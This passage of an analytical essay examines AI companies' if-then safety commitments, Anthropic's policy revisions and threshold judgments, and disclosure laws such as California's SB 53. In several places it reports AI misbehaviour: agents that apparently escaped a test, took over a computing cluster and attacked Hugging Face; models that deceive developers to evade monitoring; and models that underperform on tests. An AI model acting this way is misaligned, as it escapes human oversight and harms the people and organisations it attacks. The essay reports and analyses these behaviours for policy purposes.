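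If-then commitments could appeal to people on both sides of a dispute about an optimistic premise. Someone who thinks that AI with dangerous capabilities is decades away gives up little beyond the cost of testing by accepting a promise that takes effect only when such AI exists. But Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He wanted independent auditors and eventually regulation, and he warned that the methods might not be ready if dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years.

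### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies adopted the if-then form in May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, when they promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate protections, and explain how it would keep risks below them. In the extreme, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

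The companies were supposed to take advice from their home governments and others, but each would choose its own thresholds and judge whether its protections were adequate. When Karnofsky wrote his first paper, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published relatively detailed frameworks, and the three companies differed in how much they promised.

OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. It would release a model only if it rated medium or below with protections in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or below. Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and promised to pause if it couldn't meet the next level's requirements in time. Google DeepMind named critical capability levels but decided case by case which protections each one needed.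 If a model reached a level before the protections were ready, the company would either pause or take other steps, such as more precise tests.

California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind.

### The first conditions that companies couldn't rule out

Anthropic's policy had its first real test on 22 May 2025, when the company released Claude Opus 4. The condition was that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. It also covers virology problems, a test of evading the checks on DNA orders, and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous advice. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that Opus 4 had done better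 than earlier models at advising novices (Perrigo, *TIME*, 2025).

These results didn't show that the model had the capability, but Anthropic couldn't rule it out, so it applied its third safety level, ASL-3. By launch, it had added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and strengthened its security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) later said it had met the standard at reasonable cost, and mentioned no delay. The episode shows that a written condition can lead a company to build protections, but not that the company would hold back a valuable model if the protections weren't ready.

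Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also relaxed the security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, rather than only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's reason, recorded in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), was that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a jailbreak that anyone could copy was more likely to cause than theft. The argument is plausible for this threat, but a company can expect suspicion when it lowers a requirement just before having to meet it.

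OpenAI took a similar approach to its "high" level. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, without definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish. OpenAI made both decisions itself and released both products with extra safeguards, though it postponed full access to the coding model for outside developers, which is a modest example of delay.

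In all these cases, the companies treated doubt as a reason to apply the protections, as Karnofsky had recommended. The protections were also affordable.

### Anthropic's biology judgments in 2026

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make and use a known weapon. It meets the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. That weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

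Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it was already using on its Fable models, and reported no delay.

In November the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, with more striking evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from exercises in which people had 16 hours to work with the model on a scientific problem, involving either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Of 32 participants, 27 said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with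 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but wanted to know what result would have. The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between two models released less than two months apart, and it is a serious problem for a trigger that outsiders can't tell whether another rise that large would change anything. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make the final decision.

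After the release, Anthropic offered the model to everyone as Fable 5.2, with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical research or security work can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions. Tiered access is a sensible way to limit misuse, but Anthropic already used it for earlier versions, so it wasn't a response to a new condition.

Anthropic's confidence in its CB-2 judgments had fallen over several models. It called the judgment on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and it held the judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In 2025, uncertainty about the lower threshold was enough to trigger the response, but in 2026 uncertainty about the higher threshold was not.

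The wording of CB-2 also changed in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version applied to models that could help moderately resourced teams backed by experts, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification. However, it later wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have met the condition under the older wording.

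Crossing CB-2 might not change much for users. If that happens, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and share its analysis of the most worrying threats with policymakers. The expanded safeguards already on its models seem to cover some of this. Anthropic also recommends a much more expensive measure for the whole industry, security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing model weights, but it doesn't promise to achieve this alone.

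### Why the tests no longer settle it

Karnofsky had warned that easy tests would stop being reassuring as models improved. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly. Anthropic said this put it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high.

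Harder tests need people, and people are slow. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A trial that gave volunteers the six months in Karnofsky's example would have the same problem. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it would grow

2^(6/4.3) ≈ 2.6 times

before the volunteers were done, without counting the time to recruit them or analyse the results. A negative result would then apply to a model that was no longer the best available.

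MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive evaluations. As far as the reviewers knew, the company had last introduced an automated test for the higher threshold in May. More automated tests would be quicker, but they would help only if failing one were good evidence that the model couldn't do the real task.

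Models may also recognise a test and perform below their real ability, a possibility that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation.

When tests don't settle the question, the decision depends on judgment. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", though he thinks it usually produces good decisions. Expert judgment is better than a bad test with a precise pass mark. But outsiders can't check it the way they can check a test result, and these experts work for the company that wants to release the model.

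Anthropic found one reasonable way around this in its work on sabotage, the danger that a model might secretly undermine the company's research. Its policy required it to analyze this danger once a model crossed a threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out had become more subjective than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. If a response takes little enough effort, a company can carry it out without waiting to find out whether its policy requires it.

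### When has AI research sped up enough?

Whether a condition is met can depend heavily on how it is defined, as with the condition for AI research. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses if AI progress doubles in speed, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

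Anthropic gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient:

normal progress in a year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold

doubled progress in a year: 9 × 9 = 81-fold

In other words, the company would have to make two normal years of progress in one. This is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. The first version of the definition, from February 2026, could be read either way. Anthropic settled on the stricter reading in April and said this wasn't a significant change. But under the looser reading, the productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff might already meet the threshold.

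In July Anthropic added that progress must actually accelerate. Suppose that without AI tools progress would have slowed to threefold a year, and AI kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the threshold wouldn't be met. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect an explosion, and the threshold is supposed to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a fair reason, but a company could come to depend almost completely on AI for its research without ever crossing the threshold.

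When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. METR then found that progress at the company had nearly doubled in speed. A few days later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross the threshold either. Mowshowitz objected strongly but agreed with the judgments on biology and misalignment.

Anthropic can defend its decision because METR's central estimate is just below a doubling and AI probably didn't cause all of the acceleration. But METR's margin of error includes a doubling, and the policy covers a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed. With Opus 4, Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule the capability out. If it had applied the same standard here, it would probably have treated this condition as met.

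Even then, the policy wouldn't automatically have delayed the model. Anthropic's main new duty would have been to get an outside review of its risk report if the public version left out a lot of important information. Whether it also had to delay the model would have depended on its competitors.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some early changes were minor. For example, it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six after finding that the shorter interval led to rushed work. It admitted that it had once missed the deadline by three days. It also dropped a requirement for tests to leave a fixed safety margin, because its methods couldn't estimate the margin reliably.

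These revisions kept the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version, under which Anthropic would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind.

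Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with narrower ones for models that cross the AI research threshold.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
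| Strong evidence that all who have one, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Neither | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses influence and the ability to study the best models. Governments had moved slowly, and ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It added that a company might be unable to provide some of the protections alone. RAND's highest security standard, for instance, would probably require help from national security agencies. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

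Critics took this as proof that such promises are worth little. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some now expected it to work on safety only where this wouldn't interfere much with business. They also asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't.

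The critics are right that the difficulty of providing the protections is hardly a reason to drop the requirement to wait, because under the original design a company had to wait if it couldn't provide them. Anthropic's better argument is that pausing alone could make the world less safe if reckless competitors took the lead. But when Anthropic made the change, it said this situation hadn't yet arisen.

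Karnofsky had allowed for the problem in 2024 with an escape clause, which would release a company from its promise if a competitor that wasn't following similar rules was close to building a more capable model. That clause kept delay as the default, whereas Anthropic's new policy requires delay only if the company has good evidence about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information. Companies keep their best models and safety measures partly secret, so the last row of the table will probably apply most of the time.

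The new policy improves on the old one in other respects. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and must give the full version to at least 200 employees. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already pose. These rules make it easier for people to find out that Anthropic is taking a large risk and harder for one executive to decide alone, but they don't require the company to stop.

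In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. According to *Section 1* of an online summary of the model's system card, the company restricted the release because of the model's hacking abilities, not because its policy required it. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost for safety. It is also a warning about tripwires, since the most significant restriction on any of these releases was not the result of a tripwire.

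### Would conditions from 2020 already have been met?

Some supporters of a pause think companies should also honour conditions that nobody wrote down. They argue that a careful person in 2020 would probably have chosen to stop if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this, or come close, so on this argument companies should act as if they had made the commitment. They should pause until safety researchers agree on protections and the companies have put them in place. They should do so even if it is debatable whether a model strictly meets the condition, because the time to stop is when a system looks potentially dangerous.

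People sometimes reason this way. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, explains why he signed an open letter asking companies to slow the development of systems more powerful than GPT-4. He points out that AI systems could now trick a person into believing they were human. He probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier, before progress unexpectedly accelerated.

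The usual reply is that people chose these conditions badly because they knew little about how AI would develop. This is convincing for the Turing test. A machine that passes as human may be useful to fraudsters, but passing doesn't give it a clear route to catastrophe, so the test wouldn't satisfy Karnofsky's criteria. Even specialists can get a condition wrong. In 2023 Anthropic planned to adopt stronger protections, called ASL-3, once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. A year later it decided that this level of ability didn't justify ASL-3 and should instead lead to more testing and faster preparation.

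Hindsight is another difficulty, because anyone looking back from 2026 can pick the conditions that AI has met and forget the others. Conditions recorded in advance are better evidence, but they don't all support a pause. For example, the forecasters in the 2023 experiment said that an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem would hardly change their estimates of the risk.

The reply is much weaker for deception. "Appears to deceive people" is certainly too vague, since it covers both an invented phone number and a sustained attempt to escape control. But deception is obviously connected to losing control of AI, and someone who rejects the condition as badly worded should be able to offer a better version and say what response it would trigger. A careful list of warning signs written in 2020 would also very likely have included AI agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company,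 as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

Nobody knows what response people would have attached to conditions they never wrote, so the retroactive argument doesn't show that companies must pause now. But it does show how easily companies can excuse inaction by saying "we chose the condition badly" each time AI meets one. A company that sets its own conditions shouldn't be the only judge of whether it chose them badly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object beforehand.

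## Which events must AI developers disclose?

A company that sets its own safety conditions can usually also decide how much to tell outsiders about whether a model met them. Several governments have limited that freedom with transparency triggers, which are conditions that require a developer to disclose information but don't restrict what it builds.

Skeptics and concerned researchers both accept such rules, partly because a false alarm does little harm. With the earlier example of a sign that gave 19 false alarms for every 4 correct ones, a disclosure rule would lead to 19 unnecessary reports rather than 19 unnecessary halts in development. Reports can also provide evidence on questions the two sides disagree about, such as how much AI is speeding up AI research.

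Singer and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which governments that act too early may entrench policies that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before choosing stronger rules. AEI, a free-market think tank, also calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

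### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a foundation model as a general-purpose model trained on broad data, and a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

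Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
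- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

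The first three cover harm that has already happened. Only the deception clause could give a warning beforehand, and it has the most qualifications. This helps explain how the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody died or was injured, could fall outside the law. To apply the deception clause, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that the episode revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

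SB 53 also requires disclosures that don't depend on an incident. When a large frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its frontier models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is the closest the law comes to covering models that a company keeps for its own research.

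The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report. A provider has 2 days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

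The code covers cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt, so it might have applied to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI was testing unreleased models, and Toner and colleagues warn that the AI Act may not apply to models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws. The shorter deadline will apply only to events that the law covers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, concluded in 2026 that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack.

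| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act and code of practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office | New York State |
| What becomes public | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | Summaries of safety documents, where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk | Safety frameworks |
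| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum penalty would be about $300 million, or 300 times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

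The United States has no equivalent federal law. IFP describes two bills from the summer of 2026 that would create one. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents and require confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on the risks of internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that a company uses only internally.

Congress could also override state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, and California may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if that rule is at least as strict. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. In November 2026, California was still planning to strengthen its law.

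### What developers have reported so far

The public can't tell how many incidents developers have reported in California, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public records requests. The news site CalMatters (2025) reported that state legislators and the governor can see them, though possibly with trade secrets removed. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised summary by 1 January 2027. The State of California's page for it, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing yet.

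Enforcement is equally hard to judge. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on older laws rather than SB 53, and the EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months.

This secrecy has a legitimate purpose, because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone reproduce the escape. But it means the reports do little to settle the public dispute about AI risk. A yearly total could show whether incidents were becoming more common, but a total of zero could mean either that developers had no serious incidents or that incidents like the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify.

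### When a leading model falls below the threshold

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan also said that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

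Whether such models fall outside SB 53 depends partly on what Anthropic counted, because the law adds together the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modification. Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. If the figure had left it out, some of the models might still have been above the threshold.

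On a plain reading of California's law, most of the year's Claude models aren't frontier models. Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, because one model above the threshold is enough and Kaplan wrote only that "most" were below it. But nearly all the duties depend on the model's status rather than the company's.

| Duty of a large frontier developer under SB 53 | Does it cover a model trained with less than 10^26 operations? |
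|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The company needs a framework, but it doesn't have to cover this model |
| Publish risk assessments when releasing a model | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No, but the company must not misstate how it follows its framework |
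| Protect safety staff who report a serious danger | Yes |

The whistleblower rules apply because they refer to the company's "foundation models", while the disclosure duties refer to its "frontier models".

Anthropic publishes detailed system cards anyway, so the gap may have made little practical difference so far. But the company could publish much less about these models without breaking SB 53, except perhaps where its own framework covers them. The law penalises large frontier developers for failing to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that chooses to include smaller models might have to do what its framework says about them. The law's wording doesn't settle this, so a court would have to decide.

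Outsiders also cannot easily check which models the law covers. One person replying to backslashN guessed that several of Anthropic's Opus models were below the threshold and that its Mythos and Fable models could be above it. A regulator needs better evidence than this to decide whether a company has missed a deadline.

The EU's threshold is lower. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the AI Act's category of models with systemic risk includes those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be subject to duties in the EU but not in California. New York's threshold is also 10^26, so the same gap will exist there. Kaplan's figure is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show how many Claude models fall between the two thresholds. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU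 threshold as having systemic risk if it judges the model capable enough.

A lower threshold covers more developers. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Their forecast may be too high if it relies on the kind of public estimates that Kaplan corrected, but it is still far more models than a small regulator could study closely.

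David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, made a related objection on 30 November to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He argued that it could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's figures, published four days later, imply that most of the year's Claude models exceeded it by less than a factor of ten. The concern about small developers is reasonable, but a revenue test like California's would address it more directly than a higher compute threshold.

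### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

The big advantage of compute as a trigger is that a developer can know before training starts whether the law will apply. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, recommended using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve closer study. It also advised regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures.

The need for updates is easy to see from Anthropic's own example of a normal year, in which algorithms become three times as efficient. If a given level of capability took 10^26 operations when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the same level would take:

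after one year: 10^26 / 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 operations

after two years: 10^26 / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

By September 2027, an equally capable model would barely exceed even the EU's threshold. Soon after the law was signed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that more efficient training could put capable and risky models below its threshold of 10^26 operations. It noted that the law already did not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

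Some critics instead worried that companies would deliberately stay just below the threshold, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Nothing in Kaplan's disclosure suggests that Anthropic did this. Better algorithms alone could bring a company below the threshold without it trying.

California's legislators anticipated part of the problem in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, in a yearly review, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. However, according to a California Assembly analysis, amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions, dropped mandatory audits, and excluded models below the compute threshold.

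The simplest fix would be to extend the incident and internal-use duties to all of a large frontier developer's foundation models, which the whistleblower rules already cover. A company that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations would still be exempt. To cover such a company, the legislature could define developers by revenue or research spending instead of compute.

### What the laws don't reveal about AI research

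Even a model far above the threshold can do most of a company's research without triggering a report. Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that SB 53 and the EU code "do little" to make AI research automation visible. Neither requires a company to disclose what share of its research AI carries out, how often people review that work, or how far its private models are ahead of its public ones. Anthropic voluntarily reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development.

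AI companies' voluntary disclosures have been patchy, partly because some indicators take effort to collect and companies have little incentive to pay for that work. Other information is commercially sensitive. Companies may also choose figures that support what they want investors to believe.

Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of reporting, with detailed and sensitive information going to the government and a more general account going to the public. A company might, for example, tell officials exactly what share of its computing power it uses for experiments designed by AI, and tell the public only whether that share had risen sharply. The government could begin with voluntary partnerships through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If these failed, it could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act, or Congress could create new ones.

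IFP proposes a different division. It wants laws to cover how companies manage the risks of automated research, what incidents occur, how they protect whistleblowers, and the documents that describe how their models should behave. It recommends public disclosure of measures of capability and automation but opposes a legal mandate for it. It argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the general technical information already. It adds that OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed research on how models improve with scale in 2022.

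IFP makes a good case that companies could publish more, but a weaker case that they will. It relies on employees and industry bodies to revive a publishing norm that companies abandoned as competition grew. Under this approach, companies would still control the evidence that skeptics and concerned researchers disagree about most.

The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a transparency trigger for research automation. It would apply when an internal model, "when unprompted", has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The wording needs work because "materially" has no numerical threshold, and because companies normally instruct their models to do research, so a company could argue that "when unprompted" excludes the ordinary case.

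California may act first. In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's rules through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited Congress's inaction and AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures. The results, published on 18 November, recommend wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and transparency about automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies have no new duties until the state adopts these proposals.

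### Who can raise the alarm from inside

Employees may know about a dangerous development before any reporting deadline applies. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but Toner and colleagues note that these laws don't cover reports of activities that are alarming but legal. Letting AI run nearly all of a company's research with little supervision could be one such activity.

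SB 53 partly fills this gap. It protects covered employees who report a developer's activities when they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

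But a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds research agents might have no such responsibility, yet notice that nobody is checking the agents' work. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the definition. Older California law would protect the engineer for reporting a violation, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that broke no law. The new rules protect reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

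Extending the protection to everyone who works on frontier models would be an easy improvement. It would require no new measurements and couldn't go out of date as a compute threshold does.

### Would legal duties make companies say less?

The main objection to mandatory disclosure came from people with government experience. Some participants in the CSET workshop said that AI companies were willing to share information with agencies informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what staff disclose. SB 53 may increase that control because it prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but a cautious lawyer may still decide that publishing less is safer.

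This view has some support. The best evidence about the speed of AI research came from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which no disclosure law required. A company that feared legal consequences might not have allowed the assessment.

But if California's complaint against OpenAI is right, legal pressure led the company to reveal about three times as many loss-of-control incidents as it had published voluntarily. This is only one case, and OpenAI might have told officials more in private if they had asked. Still, the softer methods that Toner and colleagues list (informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships) work best with companies that want to cooperate.

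The other objection is that legislators will write today's measures into law and be unable to change them as understanding improves. For example, most of Anthropic's new models were below the 10^26 threshold within 15 months of the signing. An agency with the power to revise definitions could respond faster, but it could also extend its own authority, so legislators have reason to limit what it can change.

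The right approach probably depends on the kind of information. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers is easy to describe in terms that will still make sense in five years, so a fixed legal duty to disclose it would work well. Measures of research automation are less settled, so the law could require large developers to answer a short list of questions confidentially, and let an agency revise the list every year after public consultation. Officials could still ask for more informally, and companies that now publish nothing would at least have to answer the listed questions.

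## What should trigger government limits on AI development?

If a company reports that AI is doing most of its research, the government still has to decide how to respond. Several groups have proposed conditions under which governments should restrict AI development. A complete proposal needs a condition, a response, someone to judge whether AI has met the condition, and a rule for ending the response. Some of the proposals have no rule for ending the response, and others define their condition only loosely.

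### Two proposals from 2024

In May 2024, Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors published *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* in the journal *Science*. They wanted requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches capability milestones, so that the rules tighten if progress is fast and relax if it slows. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities until adequate protections exist.

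Tying limits to the rate of AI progress should appeal to people who disagree about how fast progress will be, because those who expect a plateau can expect the rules to stay light. But AI could reach a dangerous level and then stop improving, and relaxing the rules then would be a mistake, so the triggers also have to depend on how capable AI already is.

In September 2024, another group of researchers called for AI policy based on science and evidence. Their main request, quoted in Transformer, was a blueprint that "maps different conditions that may arise in society" to candidate policy responses. The conditions could be harms that have already occurred or particular AI capabilities.

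Arvind Narayanan was the clearest skeptic of catastrophic risk among the signatories. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had publicly opposed California's SB 1047, though that doesn't necessarily mean she doubted the risk it addressed. Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, signed both this document and the *Science* article, so the two camps overlapped.

The group asked for a blueprint but didn't supply the details. Transformer argued that people who are serious about evidence-based regulation should name concrete triggers, and that those who refuse may want no regulation at all. This seems a fair test, and Narayanan partly passed it in 2025 when he told Cotra under what conditions he might support a pause.

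### Two thresholds for automated AI research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most precise early conditions, with two thresholds and four recommendations. They came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from several countries. The paper's 13 co-authors include researchers at American, Canadian and Chinese institutions, which matters because limits on AI research may eventually need China's agreement.

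A company reaches Threshold One when giving up AI agents in its software research would cost it more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, according to Clymer and colleagues, it should do two things:

- **Understand its own systems.** Staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how the company trains and tests its AI. They shouldn't rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.
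- **Detect misuse of computing power.** The company should notice if its agents start unauthorised training runs, for example, or research ways to get around its monitoring.

Both protections have to work against agents that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy.

Threshold One is roughly measurable. If AI makes staff m times as productive, giving it up costs them a fraction 1 − 1/m of their output. Laying off half the staff costs about half the output, so a company crosses the threshold when m is about 2. In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's research staff was 4:

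1 − 1/4 = 75% of output lost without AI

Anthropic has probably crossed Threshold One. Staff are poor judges of their own productivity, but even if they overestimated it by nearly a factor of two, the true figure would still be above the threshold. Thomas Kwa's separate estimate was also above 2.

At least one other company wasn't ready for agents with this much freedom. According to IFP, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's own computing clusters before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The second recommendation is for companies to detect this kind of misuse.

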